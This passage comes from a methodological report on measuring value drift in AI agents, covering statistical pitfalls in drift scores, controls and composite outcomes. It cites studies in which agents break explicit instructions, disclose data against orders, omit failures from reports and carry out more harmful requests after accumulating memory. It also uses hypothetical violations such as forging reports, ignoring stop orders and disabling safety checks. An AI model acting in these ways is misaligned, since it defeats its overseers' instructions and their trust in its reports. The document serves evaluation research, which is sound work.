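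Such an omission is evidence about the agent's values only if the agent knew that it had to sell. Menon and colleagues compared instructions that explicitly covered existing shares with instructions that didn't. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only with the explicit instructions, so it probably failed with the vaguer ones because it misunderstood them. The wording made little difference to most other models, which makes ambiguity a poor explanation for their failure to sell.

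In a second task, agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to rank by medical need instead. The drift score was the proportion of pairs of patients in the wrong order. With five seeds per experiment, models that inherited a drifted record recovered much better than in stock trading. The researchers think this is mainly because the task is simpler. It may also help that patients leave the queue when doctors see them, whereas shares stay in a portfolio until the agent sells them.

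An agent that drifts in this task starts putting the sickest patients first. It has departed from its instructions, but it may be acting on a value it held all along. Experiments on goal drift can't show whether an agent's values have changed unless they measure those values separately.

### Breaches in code

Saebo and colleagues planted comments in code and scored single actions by agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. They designed each instruction so that a simple text search could detect a breach. One instruction required agents to export user records without anonymising them, and the search looked for the setting that turns anonymisation on.

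GPT-5 mini never broke that instruction without pressure, but it broke it almost every time by the end when the code contained comments in favor of privacy. Haiku 4.5 drifted the same way. Grok drifted in the opposite direction. When instructed to protect privacy, it sometimes exported raw records after seeing comments in favor of more useful data, and it told users that it was doing so.

The researchers also had a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, decide whether each breach was deliberate. They preferred the text search because the judge did not recognise intention consistently. The two methods agreed on the largest effects but disagreed about a condition without pressure, in which agents had to write test passwords into the code. The search found that GPT-5 mini and Grok broke this instruction more often as the tasks went on, but the judge did not find matching evidence of intent. The researchers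 suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction.

In that condition, an agent breaches the instruction by leaving the passwords out. An agent that forgets them and an agent that objects to them can produce identical code, and the text search counts both as breaches. The judge can tell them apart only if the agent gives some sign of its reasons, so the verdict depends partly on what the agent says. The text search is the better outcome for a claim that agents stop following instructions. A claim that their values override instructions needs a further test, such as repeating the task with the instruction restated just before it. A forgetful agent should then comply, while one that objects should still leave the passwords out.

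The search also scored refused tasks as neither compliance nor breach. An agent that refused more and more often would gradually drop out of the results without being counted as having drifted.

### When statements and behaviour disagree

Models' stated values are often a poor guide to their choices even at a single point in time. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with decisions in concrete scenarios, for ten models and 47 people. Stated values matched decisions only weakly in both groups. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar results. But a constant gap would have little effect on the results of a drift experiment. If an agent's stated score for honesty is always 20 points higher than its behavioral score, the gap cancels out when the experimenters subtract the first score from the last.

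The more serious problem arises if stated values and actions change by different amounts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models on moral dilemmas, safety and politics before and after a debate, a persuasion attempt, extended reading or web research. To measure stated beliefs, they had the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, they had it choose an action or a tool, and a judge model inferred its position from that choice. The table gives the share of stated beliefs and the share of behaviours that shifted after debates on morality and safety.

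| Model | Stated beliefs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

GPT-5's stated values changed more than twice as much as Claude's, but the two models' actions changed by almost the same amount. DeepSeek's stated values changed more than Claude's and its actions changed less, so a company choosing the more stable of those two models would pick Claude if it measured stated values and DeepSeek if it measured actions.

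When GPT-5 and Claude faced up to ten rounds of persuasion, their stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing. An experiment that stopped after a few rounds could miss much of the change in behaviour.

According to the paper's abstract, changes in behaviour align with changes in stated beliefs, but a heading in the results describes the two as misaligned. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an article about the same experiments, Geng stresses the gap between them and warns that an agent can deny any change in its position while making different choices. The figures support a view between these two, since both measures changed for every model, but the size of the change in one poorly predicted the size of the change in the other.

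Some of the gap could also be noise. Geng and colleagues had no control condition in which models answered the same questions twice with only neutral text in between, so the figures include answers that would have changed anyway. This matters most when the shifts are small. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs and 9.9% of its behaviour. Its behaviour may have drifted while its stated beliefs barely changed, or the behaviour test may give a different result one time in ten whatever the model has read. Some of the behaviour questions also only asked what the model would do, so the answers to them were statements rather than actions.

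*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tighter comparison that keeps the prompts and rules the same and changes only whether agents have working tools. Agents with tools broke rules while still giving acceptable written answers. The study covers one simulated domain, but its scoring is useful more widely because it separates what an agent says, what it attempts and what effect it has. If an agent tries to open another client's file and the software blocks it, no data leaks, and a measure of effects records nothing. The attempt is the better outcome for a study of values because the software, not the agent, prevented the leak.

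### Political attitudes after repetitive work

Imas and colleagues used stated attitudes as their main outcome in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in which each agent summarised a technical document in a team of four. Half the agents had a manager who accepted their work quickly and gave clear feedback, while the other half had one who kept rejecting adequate work over five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner and the threat of replacement. Each agent then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

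Agents that had done repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. Pay and treatment made no large difference. Repetitive work also increased support for redistribution and labour unions in Sonnet, but not in the other two models.

The main effect looks small as a percentage of the scale, with shifts of about 2% to 5%, but Cohen's d for Sonnet was −0.6, which is medium to large by convention. If Sonnet's shift was near the top of that range, at about 0.3 points, the standard deviation of its answers must have been only about half a point. When a model answers this consistently, even a shift too small to matter in practice can produce a large d. Experimenters who use survey answers as an outcome should therefore decide in advance how many points on the scale would matter.

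In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future copy of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easier version of the work. Notes from agents that had done the repetitive work also shifted the new agents' attitudes, although the notes rarely mentioned politics. This result is more relevant to a study of persistent memory than the main result, but more preliminary.

Imas and colleagues did not test whether the agents worked less carefully or sabotaged anything, but they plan to study actions next. They accept that the agents may have been playing the part of a mistreated worker, a familiar character in the text that models learn from. Some agents also wrote as if they knew they were in a study. The experiment is good evidence that repetitive work changes what these models say in a political survey. Testing whether an agent that processes insurance claims would decide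 them differently after such work requires a separate outcome based on those decisions.

### Individual agents and whole populations

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury judged agents' values from what they said in conversation. They based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and gave each persona a position on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values such as autonomy and tolerance. The personas discussed topics such as water limits for farmers in about 3,900 conversations, with each persona taking part in about six. A judge model then rated each persona as strongly on one side of a scale, leaning to one side, or balanced.

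More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, under a strict definition that counted a balanced rating as a failure. Success rates were 44.2% with GPT-4o, 44.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.1% with Gemma-4-E4B. Under a lenient definition that counted balanced ratings as successes, the rates were 52.5%, 47.5% and 37.1%.

The definition had a larger proportional effect on later drift, as in the rates given earlier for GPT-4o and Gemma. For Gemini, the rate was 3.9% under the strict definition and 1.0% under the lenient one. A persona that starts out leaning traditional and ends up balanced has drifted only under the strict definition. The lenient definition suits an experimenter worried about outright reversals, but it would miss a gradual loss of commitment.

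Several features of the design probably kept the drift rates low. The whole history included the first two conversations, which made up about a third of an average persona's total. The judge gave both ratings in a single answer, which may have made them more consistent. The personas' instructions described values as deeply ingrained and slow to change. The judge's agreement with human annotators was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few percentage points between models don't mean much.

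A judge may also mistake a style of argument for a value. When Atif and colleagues assigned communication styles at random, a persuasive style multiplied the odds that a persona would fail to express its assigned values by 3.3 to 5.0. If office work taught agents to argue more forcefully, a judge reading their conversations might report that their values had changed.

Although drift rates were low, the mix of values across the population changed considerably. The share of personas with both traditional and survival values rose from 10.3% to 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. The share balanced on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0%, 7.7% and 6.6%, respectively. Someone using these agents to simulate public opinion would therefore get a distorted picture of society.

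Much of this conflict arises because the drift rate measures change from the first two conversations, while the population figures measure it from the assigned profiles. A persona that never expressed its assigned values can therefore count as stable on the first measure and changed on the second. Most of the distortion was probably there from the beginning. The researchers could check this by also reporting the distribution after two conversations.

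Individual and population outcomes can lead to different conclusions even with the same starting point. If honesty rises by 15 points in 20 of the 40 work histories and falls by 15 in the other 20, every agent has changed but the average stays the same. The reverse happens with the uniform 5-point fall described earlier, where no agent crosses a 10-point threshold but average honesty still falls. A client who relies on one agent needs to know how often individual agents change, because improvements in other agents don't make up for a decline in that one.

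### Matching the outcome to the claim

The experimenters should choose the outcome by deciding what they want to be able to say at the end.

| Claim | Suitable primary outcome |
|---|---|
| Work changes what agents say they value | Survey answers in a new session, compared with the neutral arm |
| Work makes agents act against a value | Attempted breaches in realistic tasks, including those that software blocks |
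| Work makes agents neglect a duty | Share of required steps left undone when the instruction is explicit |
| Interviews become a worse guide to behaviour | Change in the gap between each agent's answers and its actions |
| Work changes a population of agents | Distribution of scores across all histories, at the start and the end |

In the running example, the primary outcome for honesty can be whether the report discloses the failure, because silence leaves the supervisor uninformed, just as a refusal does. The experimenters should still record lies and silences separately. If silences account for all the change, the experimenters can restore the saved memories and repeat the test with an explicit reminder to report unfinished work. If the silences then disappear, the agents had probably forgotten the duty or not realised that it applied.

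## How the formula for a drift score can create or hide drift

Experimenters who have chosen a test for honesty still need a formula that turns its scores into an amount of drift. Suppose the honesty scores of ten agent histories change by −10, −6, −4, −2, 0, 0, +2, +4, +6 and +10 points. An analyst who averages the changes finds no drift. A second analyst, who cares only about declines, counts every gain as zero and reports an average drift of 2.2 points. A third ignores the plus and minus signs and reports an average of 4.4 points.

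There are sensible reasons to use the second and third formulas. A company worried about dishonesty has little interest in agents that became more honest, and a researcher who studies stability may care about change in either direction. But test scores also vary at random. Random gains and losses cancel out in the first analyst's average, while in the other two formulas they can only add to the total.

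### Scores with a floor at zero

A model's outputs vary even when the model has not changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly sent two models the same prompts and measured how much each model's outputs varied at temperature 0.7 and at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it is noise under this report's definition of drift, because the model has had no experience that could change it.

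The effect of noise on the second analyst's formula can be worked out exactly. Let X be the measured change in one history, and suppose that the true change is zero and that X follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s and density f. The score is max(0, X). Since x·f(x) is the derivative of −s²·f(x), the average score is

E[max(0, X)] = ∫₀^∞ x·f(x) dx = s²·f(0) = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s.

With s = 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, agents that have not changed at all get an average drift score of 0.04. The standard deviation of the floored score is about 0.58s, so an average over 20 runs has a standard error of 0.013. The average is about three standard errors above zero, so a test against zero will usually show significant drift. Reducing measurement noise doesn't help, because the average and its standard error shrink in proportion. More runs make the problem worse. With 80 runs, the same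 average is six standard errors above zero.

Arike and colleagues used this floor in both of their stock-trading scores. They applied it to each pair of baseline and evaluated runs before averaging over the 20 seeds, so s here is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs. If each run varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, that difference would have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the floor would add about 0.056.

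How much the floor raised the scores depends on the model. It can't have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, because noise around the baseline would have made about half of its 240 action scores positive, and all of them were zero. Under pressure with the simpler instructions, the lowest score was 0.25. Noise alone would need a standard deviation above 0.6 to produce that score, which isn't plausible for shares of a budget. The floor matters most for small scores and for comparisons between models. For example, two models with no drift but with noise whose standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.15 would score 0.008 and 0.06, so the noisier model would appear to drift more.

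The floor also hides improvement. If agents truly improve by 0.10 and the noise is 0.10, the average score is still positive, at 0.008. Researchers who care only about declines can avoid both problems by averaging the signed differences and then using a one-sided test. If they keep the floor, applying it after averaging would still cut the false drift over 20 runs from 0.04 to about 0.009.

### Distances between value profiles

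When a study tracks several values, researchers often treat the scores as a point in space and measure how far the point moves. With five dimensions, the Euclidean distance is

d = √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅²),

where each x is the change in one dimension. If nothing has changed but each x has noise of 0.10, every square averages 0.01 and their sum averages 0.05. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22. The average distance is slightly lower, at 0.21, because the average of a square root is less than the square root of the average. So an agent with perfectly stable values appears to have moved by 0.21, and each extra dimension increases the figure.

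The same arithmetic can hide a real change. If one of the five values really falls by 0.10, the average distance rises only from 0.213 to 0.233. A signed score for that dimension would show the full 0.10 drop.

This background can be large, as it was on the personality questionnaire in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Their drift score adds up the absolute changes in five traits. Copies that discussed a budget scored 1.680 and 1.625 in the two scenarios, while copies that received the same private briefings but discussed nothing scored 0.762 and 0.713, nearly half as much. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, the copies without discussion gave the same answers before and after, so their drift was zero. The gap between the conditions grew from about 0.92 to 1.227 in one scenario and from 0.91 to 1.094 in the other. A wider gap would be expected if noise had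 been masking part of a real shift, but the models may also answer differently at temperature zero.

Signed changes show whether the agents moved in the same direction. In Zheng's study, the rises in extraversion and neuroticism with the community grants budget appeared in all eight runs, which random answering would be very unlikely to produce.

Where there is no control group, researchers can simulate one. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of four families of open models on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 percentage points between one release and the next. To estimate how much change to expect if the models had not changed, the researchers pooled the success rate across releases for each family, test and prompt format, and used it to simulate the number of correct answers 5,000 times.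 The average absolute change in these simulations was 2.22 points.

The releases therefore differ by much more than this estimate of noise. Independent sources of variation combine as squares, so if the real changes are also roughly normal and centred on zero, their average size is √(8.00² − 2.22²), or about 7.7 points, rather than the 5.78 points that simple subtraction gives. Fan and colleagues don't treat their simulation as an exact test, because it assumes independent answers, while every model answered the same 200 questions on each benchmark. Declines made up 47.5% of the changes, so the large average absolute change did not mean that the models were getting steadily worse.

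### Scoring a control in the same way

The most direct remedy is to apply the same formula to a control that should not drift (the neutral arm in the running example) and test the difference between the two arms' scores. If both arms have noise of 0.10 and neither drifts, their floored scores both average about 0.04, so the difference averages zero.

Dabas and colleagues measured tool drift in 105 scenarios. In one, a user's habit of skimming novels leads an agent to choose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. For each scenario, the researchers collected five sets of matched tool calls with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories. A fixed rule then counted the important settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. It did not subtract improvements, so random variation alone would produce a positive score.

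The degradation rate with neutral memories was 0.05 to 0.12, which might have been counted as drift without this control. Some of it is probably noise, and some may come from having any memory at all. Subtracting the neutral rate leaves a drift of 0.33 to 0.78 across the eight models. The subtraction also changes how effective a defence looks. A prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, a reduction of about a third. If the neutral rate of 0.07 is subtracted from both figures, the reduction is about 40%, assuming the prompt did not change the neutral rate too.

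Subtraction removes only what the two conditions have in common. The biased memories were written for particular tasks and, unlike the neutral ones, sometimes shared words with the available settings. When Dabas's team moved biased memories to other scenarios with no shared words, the excess fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, more than half of the original effect depended on a close match between memory and task.

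The changes in the control arm also need to be about as noisy as those in the work arm. If average honesty stays the same in both arms, but the changes have a standard deviation of 0.20 in the work arm and 0.10 in the neutral arm, the floored scores would be 0.08 and 0.04. With 40 histories per arm, a test would find a significant difference about half the time. The work agents may really have become more varied, but they have not become less honest on average. The choice of control had a similar effect in Zheng's community grants scenario. Copies with neither a briefing nor a discussion had a drift score of about 1.19, well above the 0.762 for copies with a briefing alone. Using them as the control shrinks the estimated effect of discussion from 0.917 to 0.492. There were only three such runs, but the background level clearly depends on more than the questionnaire.

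Experimenters can also reduce test noise directly by repeating each test from a saved memory. Averaging 25 independent repeats at each time point cuts this noise to a fifth. Most of the remaining spread between histories then reflects real differences.

The experimenters can also estimate the baseline from the data. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) corrects a distance between two datasets by repeatedly shuffling labels and measuring the distance that arises by chance. In the running example, the experimenters could shuffle the labels "work" and "neutral" among the 80 histories, recalculate the gap each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one.

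Even with a fixed model version, the two arms have to run at the same time. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that outputs from a single dated version of a model drifted under byte-identical requests, even though every recorded detail of the service stayed the same.

### A control whose drift is always zero

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description, the text that tells it what kind of assistant to be, also restores its old behaviour. In a pilot experiment, Tallam ran GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten security tasks, with three random seeds per task. The edited description favoured directness over caveats, and the memory held 50 short technical questions and answers. Tallam measured how far each response was from the control response to the same task and seed. One measure was embedding distance, which compares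 lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Control: original description, no memory | 0 | 0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The control scores zero because the formula compares each control response with itself. The other conditions are all compared with the control, so the table can show that responses were closer to the control after the description was restored than before. But the formula doesn't measure how far apart two control responses to the same task would be, so there is no way to tell how much of the 0.149 is drift.

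The missing number, the typical distance between two control responses, could change the headline result. Tallam divides the distance after restoration by the distance before it and gets an average of about 0.8 for both models, which suggests that most of the change survived. If two control responses typically differed by 0.14, subtracting that from both distances for GPT-4o mini would lower the ratio to roughly 0.16, below the threshold of 0.30 that Tallam set in advance. If every distance in the table were noise, the ratio would be close to 1, which would look like complete persistence.

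The pilot's other measure is the number of character edits needed to turn one response into another, divided by the length of the longer response. It depends heavily on length. GPT-4o mini's responses averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 508 with the edited description. That difference in length alone requires edits equal to 68% of the longer text, and the measured distance was 77%. Haiku's responses barely shortened, but their distance was still 73%, so two differently worded answers may be about that far apart regardless of the agent's values.

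Tallam acknowledges the length problem and that the pilot can't separate lasting change from the effect of any change to the context. A planned follow-up restores the description and clears the memory, but this sends the model exactly the same request as the control, so Tallam expects a distance at or near zero. Another planned condition uses harmless filler of the same length as the memory. It should be more informative, for the same reason that Dabas's neutral memories were.

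An earlier experiment in the same paper handles the control better because the control has a measured score and the direction of change is known, though the experiment used only five tasks and one model family. A judge model scored how far responses showed the decisive, caveat-free style of the edited description. The control scored 2.0, agents with the edited description and memory scored 7.0, and agents with the original description restored scored 5.4. So 68% of the shift, (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0), remained after the original description was restored.

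### Points or percentages

The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking when agents start from different levels. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on 100 harmful browser tasks before and after the models had stored experience from harmless work. The share of tasks carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 65% to 77% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen's rise was larger in percentage points (12 against 6), but Claude's was larger relative to its starting rate (35% against 18%).

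Of the seven models, Claude had the smallest increase in percentage points but the second largest relative increase. The paper's results table gives the relative figures, while its text describes Claude's decline as comparatively small, and both are correct. The increase in percentage points is useful for estimating how many more harmful requests will succeed. Dividing that increase by the share of requests a model did not carry out at the start gives a net loss of 7% for Claude and 34% for Qwen. Of the three measures, this comes closest to showing how much of its existing resistance each model lost.

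### One number for a whole history

A study that tests agents repeatedly for drift has to reduce each agent's series of results to a single value. The table below shows two invented agents, one that loses most of its honesty early and then stays level, and one that declines steadily. The figures are points lost since the start.

| | Early fall | Steady fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 | 0, 8, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 |
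| Final level | 10 | **12** |
| Slope per 100 sessions | 4.4 | **6.0** |
| Area under the curve, as an average loss | **8.25** | 6.0 |
| First test with a loss of 5 points or more | **Session 50** | Session 100 |

Bold figures mark the agent that looks worse. The agent with the steady fall looks worse on the final level and the slope, while the agent with the early fall looks worse on the area under the curve and the time to the first large loss. The slope also depends on when the experiment ends. If the first agent stayed at 10 until session 400, its slope would drop from 4.4 to 1.5, although the agent would be no more honest than before.

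Zhao's team found both patterns. They tested agents every 20 steps on household tasks, and the share of harmful requests the agents carried out rose sharply at first, then leveled off without recovering. In a longer run on web tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate rose slowly from about 52% to just over 55% across more than 800 steps. Stopping after 100 steps would have captured most of the first rise but little of the second. The evidence for the slow rise is also weaker. With 657 test cases, 3 points is only about one standard error if the answers at the two times are independent. Reusing the same cases probably makes the comparison more precise, but it is still one run of one model.

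*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift in conversations generally levels off. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. The divergence for Llama 3.1 70B fluctuated around 15. Much of that is probably due to Llama and GPT-4.1 being different models rather than to Llama drifting from its own starting point.

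The paper plots both the divergence at each turn and its running average, which is smoother however the model behaves. If divergence stayed at 15 for seven turns and jumped to 23 on the eighth, the running average would rise only to 16.

Dongre and colleagues also fitted a line relating each change in divergence to the level just before it. They interpret a negative slope as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium. Their slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. But a series that varies randomly around a constant level also gives a slope of about −1 without any restoring force, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Steady drift can give a negative slope too. If divergence rises by 1 each turn with noise of 2, the slope over eight turns is roughly −0.5. The fairly flat readings are better evidence than the slopes,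 and they make runaway drift over a short conversation unlikely, but eight turns are too few to detect a change as slow as Qwen's.

When drift is scored as the time to the first violation, more frequent testing makes an early false alarm more likely. With noise of 3 points and a threshold of 5, a stable agent crosses the threshold on about 5% of tests. If the tests are independent, it has an 18% chance of crossing at least once in four tests and a 62% chance in twenty. The neutral arm therefore needs the same testing schedule. Histories with no violation by session 200 also have to stay in the analysis, with their time recorded as longer than 200 sessions, because dropping them would leave only the agents that had a violation.

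Researchers can mix these summaries without pointing it out. Arike's action score pools investments over the whole evaluation phase, while the inaction score uses only the final portfolio. An agent that bought the wrong shares for five quarters and sold them all before the end would have a high action score and an inaction score of zero.

In the running example, the signed change from the first test to the last suits the question of what 200 sessions of work do to an agent. If the client cares about how many dishonest reports it will receive along the way, the area under the curve is better, and the experimenters will have to test the agents throughout.

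## Ways of combining several value dimensions into one outcome

The formula for change gives every history in the running example five results, one for each value dimension. The experimenters could make one of these the primary outcome and leave the rest for later, or they could merge all five into a composite outcome and test only that. Because the composite requires only a single test, it needs no correction for multiple tests.

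The table shows four ways of building a composite, with a version of each for the running example.

| Construction | Result for each history | Version for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Event composite | Yes or no | Did the agent commit any violation on a preset list? |
| Weighted average | A number | Mean of the five changes, each divided by its standard deviation |
| Responder rule | Yes or no | Did at least two of the five values fall by 10 points or more? |
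| Priority-ordered comparison | A win, loss or tie against each history in the other arm | Compare grave violations, then lesser breaches, then flattery |

The FDA uses the term "composite endpoint" only for event composites and calls averages and responder rules "multi-component endpoints". All four methods can produce different results from the same 80 histories, mostly because they treat improvements and rare events differently.

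### Any violation on a list

In an event composite, a history scores 1 if the agent commits at least one listed violation during the final tests, and 0 otherwise. The experimenters then compare the share of histories that score 1 in each arm. Researchers in heart trials similarly count patients who have a heart attack, have a stroke or die, though they usually also record the time to each patient's first event.

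Counting histories with at least one of several violations can increase statistical power, because each violation may be too rare to study by itself. Suppose there are four grave violations: forging a report, disclosing a client's file, ignoring an order to stop and disabling a safety check. Each occurs in 3% of neutral histories and 10% of work histories. An experiment on any one of them would need about 190 histories per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the violations occur independently, 11% of neutral histories and 34% of work histories have at least one, and about 50 histories per arm are enough.

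If the list also included a trivial lapse that half the agents in each arm commit, such as praising a poor plan, the shares would become 56% in the neutral arm and 67% in the work arm, and the experiment would need about 280 histories per arm. The result could even reverse. If work experience made agents less inclined to flatter, so that only 30% of work agents praised the plan, the share with any listed violation would be 54% in the work arm and 56% in the neutral arm. Work experience would then appear to improve behavior slightly, even though grave violations had roughly tripled.

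The FDA's advice on composites addresses this danger. It considers them suitable when researchers expect the treatment to affect all the components. The result describes a drug's overall effect only if the components are of reasonably similar importance, and it can mislead if the benefit is mainly on the least important one. A more serious component may even get worse while the total improves. The FDA therefore wants researchers to examine every component and include its results in the study report, whatever the composite result. If they also want to claim an effect on one component, they have to plan that test in advance and correct for multiple testing.

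The CLEAR trial, described in *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the cholesterol drug bempedoic acid reduced a composite of four cardiovascular events. The overall result was highly positive because there were fewer heart attacks and procedures to reopen arteries, even though slightly more patients died of cardiovascular causes on the drug than on placebo.

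When a composite outcome counts only each patient's first event, a breakdown by component can understate how often some components occurred. In the RENAAL trial of losartan for people with diabetes and kidney disease, the primary outcome was the first occurrence of a doubling of serum creatinine (a laboratory marker of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease or death. According to the FDA's breakdown, 52% of these first events were doublings of creatinine, 19% were end-stage disease and 29% were deaths. A patient whose creatinine doubled and who died a year later is counted only under creatinine, so the breakdown understates how many patients died. The FDA recommends a second count that includes every event of each type, even when it follows another.

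An analysis of first events can miss many later ones. In PARTNER, a trial of heart valve replacement, it would have missed 61 of the 144 deaths that Pocock and colleagues count, because those patients had been hospitalised first. In the running example, an agent might flatter a user in the second test situation and disclose a client's file in the ninth. Experimenters who recorded only its first violation would record the flattery but not the disclosure.

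### Averages and the direction of movement

To average the five values, the experimenters first put them on a common scale. They divide each history's change in a value by the standard deviation of such changes, which they can take from a pilot experiment. This gives five standardised changes, z₁ to z₅, and the composite is

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + w₅z₅,

where the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, each is 0.2. The FDA's example from medicine is the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which gives a patient with schizophrenia one overall rating across many symptoms.

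Averaging helps because random ups and downs in different values partly cancel. Each standardised change has a variance of 1. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

(5 + 20ρ)/25 = (1 + 4ρ)/5,

because there are five variances and twenty covariances to add up. With ρ = 0.3 this is 0.44, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.663. If work moves all five values by d standard deviations, the average also moves by d, and its standardised effect is d/0.663, or about 1.51d. If only one value moves, the average moves by d/5, and its standardised effect is only about 0.30d.

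The next table assumes a shift of half a standard deviation in each value that moves, with 40 histories per arm.

| Values that move | Standardised effect on the average | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 92% |

A test of a single value that moves by this amount has a power of about 60%. The average therefore has more power only if at least four of the five values move together. If only one moves and nobody knows which, five separate tests at the 0.01 level have about a one in three chance of detecting the change, compared with one in ten for the average.

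Adding more dimensions doesn't help much. Going from five values to twenty, all correlated at 0.3, raises the effect from 1.51d to 1.73d when they all move together, but a value that moves alone then contributes only 0.09d. Higher correlation also shrinks the gain from combining values, since five scores that rise and fall together carry little more information than one. *Who Should Decide the Outcome for a Clinical Trial?*, which builds a weighted composite for a psychological therapy, also acknowledges that components that don't respond to treatment pull the total towards zero.

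Averaging works even worse when dimensions move in opposite directions. Suppose that, compared with neutral text, work lowers rule-keeping by 0.5 standard deviations and honesty by 0.4, raises privacy by 0.6 and resistance to flattery by 0.3, and leaves acceptance of correction unchanged. The average difference is zero, so the experimenters would miss these changes however many histories they ran. Agents could plausibly show this pattern. When the coding agents tested by Saebo and colleagues broke an instruction in order to protect users' data, they would have lost points for rule-keeping and gained them for privacy.

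The weights can then determine whether the result is positive or negative. An employer who gives 30% of the weight to rules, 30% to honesty, 20% to privacy and 10% to each of the others gets −0.12 from these figures. A client who gives privacy 60% and everything else 10% gets +0.30. Equal weights are no more neutral than these, and standardising the changes weights them again. If changes in privacy have a standard deviation of 4 points and changes in honesty have one of 12, a 4-point fall in privacy counts as much as a 12-point fall in honesty. That may suit a statistician who wants to limit the influence of noisy scores, but the standard deviations don't show which fall does more harm.

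The FDA considers multi-component endpoints efficient when the effects on the components generally go in the same direction within a subject, and warns that power can suffer when they don't. An average is therefore a good primary outcome for testing the hypothesis that experience erodes an agent's values in general, but a poor one for testing the hypothesis that at least one value has changed. Which hypothesis is more realistic depends partly on whether the scores in existing AI indices rise and fall together.

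### Counting the agents that meet a criterion

A responder rule turns several scores into a yes or no for each history. In trials of transplanted islet cells for type 1 diabetes, a patient can count as a responder only if blood sugar returns to the normal range and dangerous lows disappear. The American College of Rheumatology's more flexible rule for arthritis requires improvement in two particular features of the disease and in at least three of five others.

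In the running example, an agent counts as drifted if at least two of its five values fall by 10 points or more. Gains can't cancel losses under this rule, so an agent that loses 30 points each on honesty and privacy and gains 30 each on rule-keeping and flattery counts as drifted, even though its average change is zero.

However, agents can meet this rule by chance. If changes have a standard deviation of 10 points and the five values vary independently, 18% of agents would meet it even with no average change in any value. The experimenters therefore have to compare the share of agents that meet the rule in the work arm with the share in the neutral arm, as they do with any score that can't go below zero.

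The rule also discards information, because it treats falls of 11 and 40 points the same and ignores a fall of 9 points. If work lowered every value by 5 points, 49% of work agents would meet the criterion, and 40 histories per arm would give a power of about 84%, compared with over 99% for the average of the same scores. For this reason, Pocock and colleagues advise against reducing quantitative scores to yes or no. The rule makes more sense when experimenters expect a few agents to change a lot and most not to change, or when 10 points marks a real boundary, such as the level at which a client would stop using an agent.

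### The win ratio, step by step

An event composite counts a forged report and a flattering remark equally. The win ratio was designed to avoid this by comparing the most serious outcome first. It grew out of a test that Finkelstein and Schoenfeld published in 1999, which compares patients on a ranked list of outcomes and produces a single p-value but no estimate of effect size. Pocock, Ariti and colleagues added that estimate in *The win ratio* (2012). They objected that ordinary composites emphasise each patient's first event, which is often one of the less important ones.

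In the running example, the experimenters would proceed as follows:

1. Pair each of the 40 work histories with each of the 40 neutral histories, which makes 1,600 pairs.
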